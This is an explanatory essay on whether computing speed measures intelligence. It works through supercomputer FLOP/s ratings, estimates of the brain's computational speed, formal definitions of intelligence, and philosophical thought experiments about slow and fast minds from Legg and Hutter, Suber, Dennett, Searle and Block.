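# Does computing speed measure intelligence? Slow thinkers, FLOP/s ratings and comparisons with the brain

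## Operations per second and the two questions asked about them

Computing speed is the rate at which a machine carries out elementary operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Engineers use it to rank computers. Some forecasters have also compared machines' ratings with estimates of the human brain's speed to predict when machines will match people in intelligence. Whether their conclusions follow depends on how speed relates to intelligence, and people disagree on two separate questions about that. The conceptual question is whether a mind that takes twice as long as another to reach the same answers is less intelligent or only slower. The empirical question is whether more computing power produces intelligence, or at least helps people predict when machines will have it.

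The computer's speed in the comparison is a measured figure. The TOP500 project has ranked the world's most powerful computers since 1993, and in June 2026 LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen, took first place. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives LineShine's speed on the standard test as 2.198 exaflop/s, or about 2.2 billion billion operations per second. LineShine was still first in November, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

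Nobody can run that test on a brain, so the brain's half of the comparison is an estimate. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Rise of the Robots*, an article from 1999, put the brain at 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions per second and expected machines of that speed to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a study for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, "which may be very hard to create". LineShine runs at about 2,200 times that speed. But Carlsmith also saw a chance, below 10%, that the job needs more than 10²¹ operations per second, in which case LineShine would be hundreds of times too slow.

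### What the ratings count

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation, as a string of digits and a power that places the decimal point. Amounts of computation are measured in FLOP, and speeds in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. (Older texts write FLOPS for the speed, which is easy to misread as a plural.) An exaflop/s is 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Moravec counted instructions instead, and an instruction may be an addition or just the storing of a result in memory, so the two brain figures are in similar but not identical units.

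A processor works in time with a clock, an internal pulse that sets when each step begins. Clock speed is the number of pulses, or ticks, per second. LineShine's clock ticks 1.55 billion times a second, which is not especially fast: the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, ninth on the June list, ticks 2.2 billion times. Yet LineShine carries out about five times as many operations per second as Fugaku, because far more happens at each tick. TOP500 (2026) lists 13,789,440 cores for it, a core being a unit that can follow its own instructions, and the published totals imply 128 operations per core per tick. Multiplying these gives

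13,789,440 cores × 1.55 billion ticks per second × 128 operations per tick ≈ 2.736 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

This is the peak rate, the speed the machine would reach if every arithmetic unit were busy all the time. Real jobs leave some units idle. LineShine reached about 80% of its peak on the standard test. El Capitan, the American machine in second place, reached only 64% of its peak, but that peak is higher, at 2.821 exaflop/s, so it would rank above LineShine by peak rate. Arithmetic speed is also only one possible limit on a machine. Carlsmith points out that tasks also need memory and enough bandwidth to move data in and out of it.

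Work is parallel when many units do it at the same time. In serial work, each step needs the result of the step before, so extra units don't shorten it. The brain is extremely parallel. On the estimates Carlsmith finds most plausible, a neuron fires between once a second and once every ten seconds, which is very slow by a computer's standards, but the brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons.

A "fast" computer can have low latency or high throughput. Latency is the time from a question to its answer, and throughput is the amount of work finished per second across all the tasks running at once. If one clerk takes an hour to complete a form, a hundred clerks can complete a hundred forms in that hour. The office's throughput is a hundred times higher, but anyone waiting for one particular form still waits an hour. Several clerks could finish a single form sooner by sharing it if its parts were independent.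 However, if forty minutes of the work consists of entries that each depend on the one before, no number of clerks will finish it in less than forty minutes.

FLOP/s measures throughput, the amount of arithmetic a machine does per second. That figure alone is not enough to work out latency, the time the machine will take to answer a given question. When people call a person quick, they usually mean that the person answers sooner, which is low latency. A comparison of FLOP/s between a machine and a brain can therefore confuse the two meanings of speed without anyone noticing.

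A rate is also easy to confuse with a total. At its measured speed, LineShine performs about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP in a day. A machine a thousandth as fast would need a thousand days to reach the same total, and it would produce the same result if it ran the same program and had enough memory.

For AI systems, total FLOP matters at two stages. Training compute is the total FLOP that developers use to produce a model by adjusting it until it performs well. Test-time compute is the FLOP that the finished model uses to answer a question. Training normally takes far more compute than any one answer because, as Carlsmith notes, training a system requires running it a great many times. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, trained on about 5 million games. Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is an estimate for running a system as capable as a brain. It does not cover the compute needed to produce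 one, which is one reason Carlsmith did not conclude that such systems were close once fast enough hardware existed.

Suppose that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the human brain and that somebody has written the software to do it. The V100, a chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Given enough memory, it could run the same software, but it would take ten seconds to do what a brain does in one. It would be a slow thinker, a mind that reaches the same conclusions as ours but takes longer.

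### A working definition of intelligence

Whether the slow thinker is less intelligent depends on what "intelligent" means. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed a collection of psychologists' definitions to an "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". John McCarthy (2007) had nearly the same idea in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, defining it as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". A program that plays superb chess and can do nothing else has very little intelligence in this sense, because it can reach goals in only one setting.

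Legg and Hutter also turned the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent (a person, an animal, a program) and μ is an environment that produces rewards. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so the weight 2^(−K) halves with every extra bit and simpler environments count for more. The sum runs over every environment with a bounded total reward that a computer could in principle simulate. Nobody can calculate the result exactly, because no procedure computes K for every case. The definition is still precise, and it contains no term for the number of operations the agent performs or the computing resources it uses.

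Quickness does matter when it is measured in experiences rather than seconds. An agent that learns from a few examples will collect more reward than one that needs thousands, and Legg and Hutter suggest that one could call such an agent "data efficient". A slow thinker could still be very data efficient.

Other definitions of intelligence include time. Legg and Hutter quote the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who defines intelligence as the ability to use limited resources optimally, "including time", to achieve goals. Since definitions differ on whether speed is part of intelligence, quoting one cannot settle the question.

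In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) also define intelligence by the achievement of goals, but they reject the "linear model", which places all minds on one scale from less to more intelligent. They argue that goals and environments vary so much that any way of weighting them into one number is arbitrary. If they are right, no single figure, including FLOP/s, could measure intelligence.

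### Three claims about speed

Someone who compares a machine's FLOP/s with a brain's may mean that speed is intelligence, that enough speed guarantees intelligence, or that speed helps predict intelligence. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another, and a person can consistently accept the third while rejecting the first two.

The claim that speed is intelligence, or at least part of it, is about the concept of intelligence, so no benchmark result could establish it. It depends on whether two minds that differ only in how long they take also differ in intelligence. The obvious test case is the slow thinker, and the main difficulty with calling it just as intelligent as a fast thinker is that some situations require an answer before it can produce one. The view that general minds differ only in speed and memory also bears on the claim, because it leaves little else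 for a difference in intelligence to consist of. Whether AI systems already think faster than people is indirectly relevant too, because if speed is part of intelligence, their lead or lag in latency affects how intelligent they are, and otherwise it mainly affects how useful they are.

Hardly anybody would claim that enough speed alone guarantees intelligence, since a fast machine without a program does nothing. Moravec came fairly close in *Rise of the Robots*, which rests on the explicit assumption that "greater computer power will eventually lead to human-level mental capabilities". Moravec also said the assumption would be refuted if robots still lacked particular human or animal skills once their computers had the power to match a whole brain.

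McCarthy, who had been Moravec's adviser, took the opposite view. Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that McCarthy thought existing computers were sufficient and the field was waiting for theoretical breakthroughs, jokingly "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec, working on computer vision in the early 1970s, had found the laboratory's mainframe far too slow for even simple stereoscopic vision in real time. McCarthy still held his view in 2007, when he wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them".

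Part of this disagreement may be over the phrase "in real time". A program that takes an hour to interpret a pair of pictures may do so correctly, but it cannot steer a robot across a room. Moravec wanted machines that acted in the world, so slowness looked like a lack of ability. The rest is empirical and depends on how much computation a brain's work requires, how much of a machine's rated speed is available for such work, and what happens when the same system gets more computation and nothing else changes.

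The claim that speed helps to predict intelligence is weaker, since it requires only that computing power and AI performance rise together in a regular way. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) predicted that cheap machines would have the necessary processing power and memory in the 2020s.

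Computing power could predict AI performance for more than one reason. Height predicts vocabulary among schoolchildren because older children are both taller and know more words, not because growing taller teaches them words. Computing power might likewise rise alongside AI performance because money and effort flow into both, or it might be one of the causes. A forecaster can ignore the difference as long as the pattern holds, but it matters if the pattern breaks, for instance because of algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that let a system reach the same result with less computation. Experiments that give one system more computation can help to separate the two explanations. The record of dated forecasts is a more direct test of whether the prediction works.

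## The case that a slower mind is not a less intelligent one

Some measures of mind reward speed directly. Freitas (1984), in *Xenopsychology*, a magazine article about how alien minds might work, proposed a "Sentience Quotient", or SQ, that would rank every possible mind on one scale:

SQ = log₁₀(I / M)

I is the rate at which a brain processes information, in bits per second, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely answers. M is the brain's mass in kilograms. The scale is logarithmic, so each point represents a factor of ten. Freitas put a human neuron's mass at about 10⁻¹⁰ kg and its processing rate at 1,000 to 3,000 bits per second. Dividing 1,000 by 10⁻¹⁰ gives 10¹³, so people score +13. The Cray I, a supercomputer of the time, scored about +9. The Venus flytrap, a plant that snaps shut on an insect after two touches, scored about +1.

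Suppose that everything in a person's brain runs a hundred times slower and nothing else changes. Each neuron handles 10 bits per second instead of 1,000, I/M falls to 10¹¹, and the person's SQ drops from +13 to +11, halfway to the Cray I's. Yet the person still plays the same chess moves, gives the same proofs and makes the same mistakes, though a minute's thought now takes an hour and forty minutes.

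Freitas cautioned that SQ only "delimits maximum potential intellect", and that a badly programmed brain with a high SQ "could still be very stupid". But the person's SQ has fallen by two points while their answers have stayed the same, and it is hard to say what they have lost except time. Freitas also thought that a mind with a larger SQ should be a better thinker if all else is equal. All else is equal here, so by his reasoning the person should now be a worse thinker.

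The scores also depend heavily on what is counted as I and M. In an earlier version, Freitas's *Xenology* (1979) counted the connections between neurons, made a large deduction for redundancy and divided by the mass of the whole body. This gave people a score of about +10, so the change of method moves their score further than a hundredfold slowdown does. Scientific American has reported work by Meister and Zheng that puts human processing much lower, with people making decisions at only about 10 bits per second. Dividing that by the mass of a brain, about 1.4 kg, gives an SQ of roughly +1, about the same as the flytrap's.

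Dividing by mass is questionable in itself. Legg and Hutter, whose definition of intelligence has no term for computing resources, imagine a rat that learns and solves problems as well as a human. They argue that nobody would call the rat more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. But a rat's brain weighs about 2 grams, so if it processed information at the human rate, the rat's SQ would be almost three points higher than a human's.

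### The slow-thinker argument

The trouble with SQ is an instance of a more general argument, which people often put in terms of an imaginary species:

1. The members of some species think exactly as humans do, going through the same steps in the same order, but each step takes them a hundred times as long.
2. Given enough time, they therefore solve every problem that humans solve and reach every conclusion that humans reach.
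3. Two minds that can solve the same problems and reach the same conclusions are equally intelligent.
4. So the slow species is as intelligent as humans, and a difference in speed is not in itself a difference in intelligence.

The first premise is a stipulation. The second depends on several conditions covered by "given enough time". A proof that takes a human mathematician a week would take a slow one nearly two years. If the slow species lived for eighty years, each member would do less than ten months of human-speed thinking in a lifetime and would die before finishing school. To make the comparison fair, we have to slow their ageing and forgetting as well, so that they live for 8,000 years. Whatever they are thinking about must also stay the same until they finish.

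The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which is a claim about what the word "intelligent" means. Ordinary usage doesn't clearly support it. Teachers call a child bright for finishing early, and a chess player who finds the winning move in a minute impresses us more than one who needs all afternoon. A defender of the premise can answer that quickness is good evidence of intelligence among people, because people who think well usually also think fast. That would explain why we admire quickness without making it part of intelligence. The slow species is a useful test because it thinks well but slowly.

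### Speeding up a virtual world

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter, Legg's co-author, considered a virtual world whose inhabitants are software, perhaps copies of human minds. He asked whether their intelligence grows as their computers keep getting faster.

Suppose first that the extra computing power speeds up the virtual world's inhabitants and their surroundings equally. The inhabitants would notice the change only if they could observe the real world. A dropped cup would still seem to take half a second to reach the floor, because their thoughts and the cup would have sped up by the same factor. People outside would appear to them, in Hutter's words, "slower (but not dumber)". If the virtual world ran a thousand times faster than ours, an outsider who took five seconds to answer a question would seem to take 83 minutes, but the answer would be just as good.

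This is the slow-thinker argument with us as the slow species. It is persuasive partly because nobody in the story has changed except relative to someone else's clock. If the insiders had become a thousand times more intelligent, they would have done so without having any thoughts they would not have had anyway.

Suppose next that only one inhabitant speeds up, while its surroundings don't. This agent has more time to think between events, so it can reflect more on each observation and should make better decisions. But it gets less new information for each hour of its own thinking. Hutter suspects that extra thought can help only so much when information is limited, though he calls this much less clear.

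Speeding up only an agent's surroundings has the same effect as slowing down the agent. Hutter's example is an office worker whose colleagues respond very slowly. The worker would get more done if the colleagues sped up, and to the worker this would be the same as being slowed down. More information arrives before each decision, so decisions are better informed but less thought through. Hutter concludes that the change "does not necessarily make the agent dumber", as long as the agent has enough computing power left to process what arrives.

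The extra power could instead go into adding inhabitants, which would raise the world's throughput without changing each inhabitant's latency. Nobody would think faster, and individual intelligence would stay the same. Hutter leaves open whether the society as a whole would become more intelligent. He notes that ant colonies seem cleverer than ants, but that decisions do not clearly improve as more people take part in them.

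The effect of a change in speed depends on what else changes with it and on whose clock we use to measure the results. Hutter says a slowed agent makes "less intelligent decisions" when judged by the environment's clock, but better informed ones when judged by its own. Speed is clearly separate from intelligence only when everything changes speed together.

Hutter thinks it is "non-trivial to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence", mainly because some methods turn extra computation into better answers. With these methods, called anytime algorithms, a user can stop at any point and take the best answer so far, which tends to improve the longer the algorithm runs. One example is a chess program that searches through possible continuations. If it has one minute per move, a faster computer lets it search further in that minute and play better. A spectator who sees only the moves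 would correctly say that the program had become a stronger player.

Perfect play is easy to find in noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), and a program that already plays perfectly gains nothing from a faster computer except quicker moves. Perfect play exists in chess too, but finding it by searching every line to the end would take more computation than anybody could carry out, so extra speed remains useful in chess long after it has stopped being useful in noughts and crosses. Most problems worth caring about are probably more like chess, and a real mind with more time to think would often reach different conclusions. This limits how far we can generalise from a species that reaches exactly the same conclusions as us.

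Hutter also raises a puzzle about software. If faster hardware does not make a program more intelligent, then presumably rewriting the program to give the same outputs in less time doesn't either. The programmer discovered the faster method, and a program that merely contains it may not have discovered anything. Many people will still find this harder to accept than the point about hardware, because discovering a faster method clearly seems to take intelligence.

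### A definition with no clock in it

Some definitions of intelligence imply the third premise outright. The clearest example is the formula of Legg and Hutter, which adds up the reward V that an agent π can expect in each environment μ and counts simpler environments for more. If there were a penalty for slow thinking, it would have to be in V, which is the expected value of a sum:

V(π, μ) = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …)

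E means the average over everything that might happen, r₁ is the reward on the first turn, r₂ the reward on the second, and so on. The subscripts count turns, not seconds. In Legg and Hutter's set-up, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, then waits as long as the agent takes to reply with an action before sending anything else. The agent is just a rule that takes the history so far and gives the next action, or the probabilities of the possible actions. The formula doesn't depend on how the agent arrives at that action.

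Legg and Hutter's "Two Coins Game" shows how their mathematical framework leaves out thinking time. Someone tosses two coins, and a player who correctly guesses the number of heads keeps the coins. As Legg and Hutter first describe the game, the player must guess before the coins settle, which puts a slow player at a disadvantage. In the mathematical version, the coins do not land until the player has guessed. If the coins are fair, a player who always guesses one head will win half the rounds, whether each guess takes a second or a year.

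Slowing an agent down therefore cannot change its score. If two agents respond to every history in the same way but one takes a hundred times longer, their expected rewards are the same in every environment, so their sums are the same too.

The main criticisms of the formula don't affect this result. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the measure depends on an arbitrary choice of reference machine, the idealised computer whose program lengths define each environment's complexity. It also objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Legg and Hutter accept that changing the reference machine can change which of two agents scores higher. But a fast agent and a slow copy of it score the same in every environment, so their totals are equal however the environments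 are weighted.

Legg and Hutter chose to leave speed out of their definition, so none of this proves that speed is irrelevant to intelligence. They argue that adding resource limits to a definition is "either superfluous, or wrong". If limited computing power is an unavoidable part of reality, a definition doesn't need to mention it. If it is avoidable, and somebody discovers a vastly more powerful kind of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they used so much computation. Legg and Hutter describe finding the methods that give the most intelligence per unit of computation as a key goal of AI research, but they treat this efficiency as separate from intelligence itself.

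The second half of that reasoning is stronger than the first. As the rat example suggests, it seems wrong to mark a mind down for the resources behind it. But it isn't obvious that time limits are superfluous. The formula rewards a late answer as much as a prompt one, but in the real world a late answer is often worth nothing. Leaving time limits out of the definition therefore changes which agents score well, even though every real agent faces them.

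A definition of intelligence can include a time limit. *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* describes a proposal by Orseau and Ring in which the agent is a program on a particular computer, and the computer reads off an action after every fixed period, whether or not the program has finished its computation. A slow program often won't have its answer ready in time, so it collects less reward and scores lower. The rest of the mathematics can stay much as it was. *The AI Definition and a Program Which Satisfies This Definition* instead defines AI as a program whose efficiency is "unimportant", though it acknowledges that in real life we only care about programs we can use in reasonable time. Both definitions are workable, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either.

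### Turning the speed down with a knob

A mind slowed a hundredfold is fairly easy to imagine. It is harder to believe in one that takes a million years over a sentence, but if the third premise is right, the size of the slowdown should not matter. The philosopher Peter Suber considered such extreme cases in *Mind and Baud Rate* (1989). He asked whether a mind depends on its "baud rate", by which he meant the speed at which the parts of a brain exchange information. He pointed out that we could, in principle, reproduce the exchanges in a brain by carrying marbles at walking pace between pails light years apart.

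Suppose we could control how fast a brain's electrical and chemical signals travel. As we slowed them down, the mind might stop abruptly at some point, fade gradually, or carry on exactly as before but take longer.

A fast processor and a slow one can run the same software and do the same work, so speed makes no difference in that case. The pressure in a balloon also comes from the activity of many small parts, but it drops when the air molecules slow down. Speed is essential to pressure because pressure consists in how hard and how often the molecules hit the rubber. Neither comparison settles whether a mind is more like the software or the balloon.

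Suber's argument for the software answer starts from the fact that signals take time to pass between neurons, yet nobody's experience has jerks or pauses in it. These gaps may be too short to notice, or we may be unable to notice them however long they are, because the mind that would notice them consists of those same signals. A finger cannot feel the empty space inside its own atoms, and Suber thought that this might not depend on the finger's size. In a note added in 2000, he concluded that if the gaps are undetectable in principle, turning down the knob would not dim the mind, which "could be just as sharp, only slower."

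Reducing Suffering's *Do Smaller Animals Have Faster Subjective Experiences?* similarly claims that, if we ignore the outside world, a toothache that lasts one minute in one brain is indistinguishable from the same toothache spread over two minutes in a brain that runs half as fast.

Suber's conclusion is conditional, and he was mostly asking whether a slow mind would exist at all, which is not quite the same as asking how intelligent it would be. He also saw that the reasoning might go too far. If any speed is enough, perhaps zero is too, and a program on a disk in a drawer is already a mind. The slow-thinker argument avoids this problem more easily. Its second premise fails only at a speed of zero, because a mind running at a billionth of our speed still reaches its conclusions eventually, while a stopped one never does.

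The knob also casts some doubt on the Chinese Room, an argument against thinking machines that John Searle introduced in 1980. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of instructions. Chinese symbols come in through a slot, and the person follows the instructions to send back sensible replies in Chinese. Searle argued that nothing in the room understands Chinese, so following rules for manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding, and that following such rules is all a computer does.

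Suber noticed that the Chinese room is also extremely slow. Someone looking up rules by hand would take far longer over a sentence than a brain or a computer does, and Suber thought that "this fact alone gives great intuitive appeal" to the conclusion that there is no intelligence in the room. If speed doesn't matter to intelligence, the example gets much of its force from something irrelevant.

The slowness of Searle's Chinese room explains why the example is so persuasive, but it doesn't refute it. Searle's stated argument is about symbols and meaning, and he could repeat it about a person who worked a billion times faster. But readers who felt sure that the room doesn't understand Chinese can ask themselves whether they would feel as sure if it answered instantly.

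The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland make a related point in *Could a machine think?* (1990). They imagine a critic of James Clerk Maxwell, who suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The critic pumps a magnet up and down in a dark room. Maxwell's theory implies that this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the critic concludes that such waves cannot be light. Maxwell could correctly reply that the magnet is moving too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, and that the waves are far too long and too weak for a human eye to detect. The Churchlands argue that the Chinese Room may likewise seem to lack understanding only because we don't know what understanding looks like in such an unfamiliar form.

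The luminous room both helps and hurts the case for the slow thinker. It shows that failing to see something in a slow system is poor evidence that it isn't there. But slowing the magnet also changes what it produces. At one stroke per second the waves are 300,000 km long, and nobody could read by them. The Churchlands' Maxwell calls the result luminance of a very feeble grade. If slow thought were like that, it would be a feeble grade of thought, and Suber's mind that is "just as sharp" would be impossible. Light and computation seem to differ here, though, since slowing a computer doesn't make its answers worse.

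The Churchlands come closer to the slow thinker when they discuss another of Searle's examples, a gymnasium full of people who each play the part of a neuron. They calculate that a faithful version would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than the population of 10,000 Earths, because the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with over a thousand connections each and they assign a person to carry messages across every connection. If someone did assemble it, they say, the result might be a "large, slow, oddly made but still functional brain", and the natural assumption would be that it could think. They add that this isn't guaranteed, because the theory of the brain behind the example might be wrong, but they don't give its slowness as a reason for doubt.

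### Fast answers without thought

Fast answers can also be unintelligent, and the easy examples involve wrong answers. Mind Matters' *For Computers, Smart Is Not the Same Thing as Fast* describes two computers trying to solve x + 2 = 5. The first is the fastest supercomputer in the world, but its program tries only negative numbers, so it never finds the answer. The second is a pocket calculator that starts at 0 and counts upwards, and it finds the answer on its fourth attempt.

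Fast answers that are correct make a more interesting case. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that could pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Only a finite number of sentence sequences can be typed in an hour. In Block's thought experiment, a huge team of programmers has listed and stored every sequence that makes a sensible conversation. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the sequences that begin with it, picks one at random and types its next sentence. When the judge replies, the machine looks for sequences that begin with all three sentences, and it continues this way until the hour is up.

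The programmers made sure in advance that every reply would be sensible, but in Block's view the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of it. Block compares the machine to someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, and who can therefore make brilliant moves without being any good at chess.

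In one version of Block's machine, the list is arranged as a branching tree, so each new sentence only requires following the right branch. Block does not say how fast the machine is, but we can suppose that it replies instantly. It would then reply faster than any human and match the quality of our answers. If Block is right that it does not think, then fast, correct answers are not enough for intelligence, and how the machine produces them must also matter.

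The obvious objection is that the machine would be too large to build. Assuming 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and a conversation of a hundred sentences, Block calculates 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the size doesn't matter, because the machine is a counterexample to a definition. If intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies, then anything with that capacity would have to be intelligent, including things nobody could build.

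Another objection, which Block credits to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, bears more directly on speed. Many AI researchers saw intelligence as the ability to avoid an explosion of search, in which every extra step in a task multiplies the work by a factor such as ten. Perhaps the definition should count sensible replies only if the system produces them without such an explosion. Block answers that this concedes his main point, since it makes intelligence depend on what happens inside the system. He also thinks the revised definition may exclude humans, because our brains might only postpone the explosion long enough to get by.

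Dennett's amendment brings efficiency into the definition, but it would not count against the slow thinker, because it concerns how much the work grows as the task gets longer. If every step takes a hundred times as long, every task takes a hundred times as long, and the pattern of growth stays the same. Someone could therefore hold that intelligence requires efficient methods, however long they take.

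Legg and Hutter discuss Block's machine and disagree with him. If a system succeeds in a wide range of environments, they don't care whether it does so by a clever method or with "an unfeasibly gigantic look-up table". They disagree partly because Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than somebody else. But the slow thinker does well under either account. It gives the same answers as a human, which is what matters to Legg and Hutter, and it reaches them by the same steps, so Block's objection to his machine wouldn't apply. A defender of the third premise doesn't have to decide whether intelligence lies in the answers or in the process, because slowing a mind down changes neither.

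### Where the argument needs unlimited time

However, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* that "Speed is what distinguishes intelligence." His example was evolution, which arrived at flight through an immense number of birds, though no single bird ever worked out how to fly. If it doesn't matter how long a solution takes, it seems we should call evolution intelligent, which most people would rather not do.

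Evolution differs from an inventor in more than speed, though. It keeps whichever accidental changes work, without anything that looks like reasoning about wings. Even if it were fast enough to produce a flying animal in an afternoon, it would still be trial and error. So our reluctance to call evolution intelligent may come from its method rather than its speed. The example of the slow species avoids this problem because that species thinks as we do, only more slowly.

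The second premise has a more serious problem. The slow species can do everything we can "given enough time", which assumes that there are no deadlines. Suppose a human takes t seconds to solve a problem and a slow thinker takes 100t. With a time limit of one hour, the human can solve any problem for which t is at most 3,600, while the slow thinker can solve only those for which t is at most 36. The slow thinker would fail an ordinary school examination. It would also fail Block's one-hour Turing test, because it would get through only as much conversation as a human does in about half a minute. The two minds can solve the same problems only if there is no time limit, or if the limit is long enough for the slow thinker to finish.

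A mind can also fail the Turing test because of a speed difference in the other direction. In a passage quoted by Block, Alan Turing considered a person trying to pass for a machine, who would be given away at once by "slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic". Turing did not conclude that the person could not think. He worried about the reverse case, in which a machine might think but fail the test because it thinks very differently from a human. Failing a test because of a difference in speed therefore doesn't show that a mind lacks the ability being tested.

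Whether speed matters in an examination depends on what the examination is for. When an algebra examination is meant to test understanding, the time limit is mostly a convenience, and a sensible examiner would give a slow thinker more time. But in an examination for selecting air traffic controllers, speed matters because answering in time is part of the job. The argument that a slower mind is not a less intelligent one assumes that speed matters as little in the rest of life as it does in the algebra examination. Dennett, as quoted by Suber, rejects this and holds that a creature too slow to cope with its surroundings is not "practically intelligent".

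Even without its third premise, the argument still gives us strong reason to reject the idea that speed and intelligence are the same thing. If they were, the supercomputer that tries only negative numbers would be more intelligent than the calculator, and far more intelligent than a slow thinker who can prove theorems. This is wrong even if deadlines matter a great deal, because the supercomputer would fail however long it had.

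We do need the slow-species argument to show that speed is no part of intelligence, but it is much weaker for that purpose. Someone who thinks that intelligence includes coming up with answers in time will say that two minds with the same untimed abilities can still differ in intelligence, and that the slow species is an example. Describing the species in more detail won't change their mind, because they already accept the description and disagree about whether the hours it takes should count.

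## The case that speed relative to the world is part of intelligence

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Fast Thinking* (1987) that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence, because there is often limited time to respond to events in the world. An animal that takes an hour to recognise a predator will be killed before it can act, however good its reasoning is.

Dennett made the point using *Flatland*, Edwin Abbott's 1884 story about intelligent beings in a two-dimensional world. A critic had objected that flat beings couldn't be intelligent because intelligence needs dense wiring, and on a flat surface even five points can't all be connected to one another without two wires crossing. Dennett replied that wires can cross if signals take turns at the junction, as cars do at traffic lights. A flat brain could therefore have any connections, but it would run slowly. He thought the slowness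 was the real problem, since a creature that can't keep up with its surroundings is not "practically intelligent".

He added that only relative speed matters. If everything important in the world happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down a hundredfold and lose nothing. In our world, that slowed mind would be "worse than moronic". He denied that any particular speed has a mysterious power to produce thought.

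Dennett then imagined two machines running the same program, one about a million times slower than the other. The slow one could be made of beer cans tied together with string. In one sense they have the same capabilities, since they give the same outputs for the same inputs. But only the fast one can guide a body through the real world. If it takes a fifth of a second to see a ball coming and duck, the slow one takes more than two days. Dennett concluded that we may call the fast machine "literally a mind" but not the slow one.

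This is the slow-thinker case again, but Dennett reaches the opposite verdict. The two sides disagree only about that verdict, since both accept that the twins compute the same function and that the slow twin gets hit by the ball. Dennett calls mindhood an "honorific" here, which suggests that he saw granting it as partly our choice.

Dennett's argument doesn't support ranking minds by FLOP/s. A rate that is ample in a slow world could be far too low in a fast one, and meeting a deadline takes low latency, which a high rate doesn't guarantee. (Dennett did think that the brain meets its deadlines only because it works in parallel.) The argument also supports treating speed as a threshold more than as a scale. If a ball arrives in half a second, a machine that ducks in a microsecond survives no better than one that ducks in a fifth of a second. Extra speed keeps helping only when something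 else, such as a rival, keeps shortening the deadline.

Another of Dennett's remarks fits awkwardly with the claim that speed is essential. He asks whether some patients with Parkinson's disease are demented or have normal brains that run terribly slowly. He says, correctly, that the condition is crippling either way. But the question makes sense only if being slow is different from being demented, and a doctor would want to know the answer.

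In the other remark, Dennett considers what would follow if AI researchers wrote the right program but no computer could run it fast enough to control a robot. He thought this would ruin the engineering project but would not undercut the researchers' claim to have "uncovered the essence of mentality". If so, the essence is in the program, and speed is needed only to make the program useful. Yet he also compared people who call such a program "right" to someone defending President Reagan's missile shield on the ground that its software could certainly be written, though it would run a thousand times too slowly to intercept a missile. Missile-defence software is worthless if it runs too slowly, and the two sides disagree about whether the same is true of a mind.

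Dennett suspected that only an organic brain could run the right program in time. Each neuron might be computing with its own molecules, and chips simulating those molecules would then be too slow. He admitted that this was speculative, and the neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás had told him that a neuron couldn't exploit the speed of its molecules because the molecules' signals spread too slowly. Still, Dennett said he would bet a considerable sum that anything with the real-time cleverness of C-3PO, the talking robot in *Star Wars*, had an organic brain controlling it. Computers now hold conversations in real time, so he would have lost that bet at least as far as talking is concerned.

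### Suber's internal and external rates

Peter Suber, who imagined a knob that slowed every signal in a brain, thought that Dennett had failed to distinguish two kinds of speed. The external rate is the speed a creature needs to survive in changing surroundings. The internal rate is the speed, if there is one, at which the parts of a brain must exchange signals to produce a mind. Dennett had remarked that consciousness seems, from the inside, like a light that is either on or off, and Suber used this to describe the internal rate as the speed needed to turn the light on.

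Suber accepts almost all of the case for the external rate. He agrees that a creature needs it to get by, and he finds it attractive to treat intelligence as a relation between an organism and its environment, because this makes intelligence somewhat less mysterious. But he objects that a creature can't act successfully unless something like intelligence is already going on inside it. Dennett could answer that what goes on inside counts as intelligence only because it can guide action, and Suber offers little against that.

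But Suber also draws a consequence that Dennett has to accept. If the environment sets the required speed, then slower environments could be home to slower minds, and there is no point at which this stops. Intelligence has no minimum internal rate. Even Suber's pails, light years apart, could make up an intelligent being, provided that the pattern of exchanges between them was right. (Suber thought that such patterns were stupendously rare, so we needn't worry that every rainstorm is thinking.)

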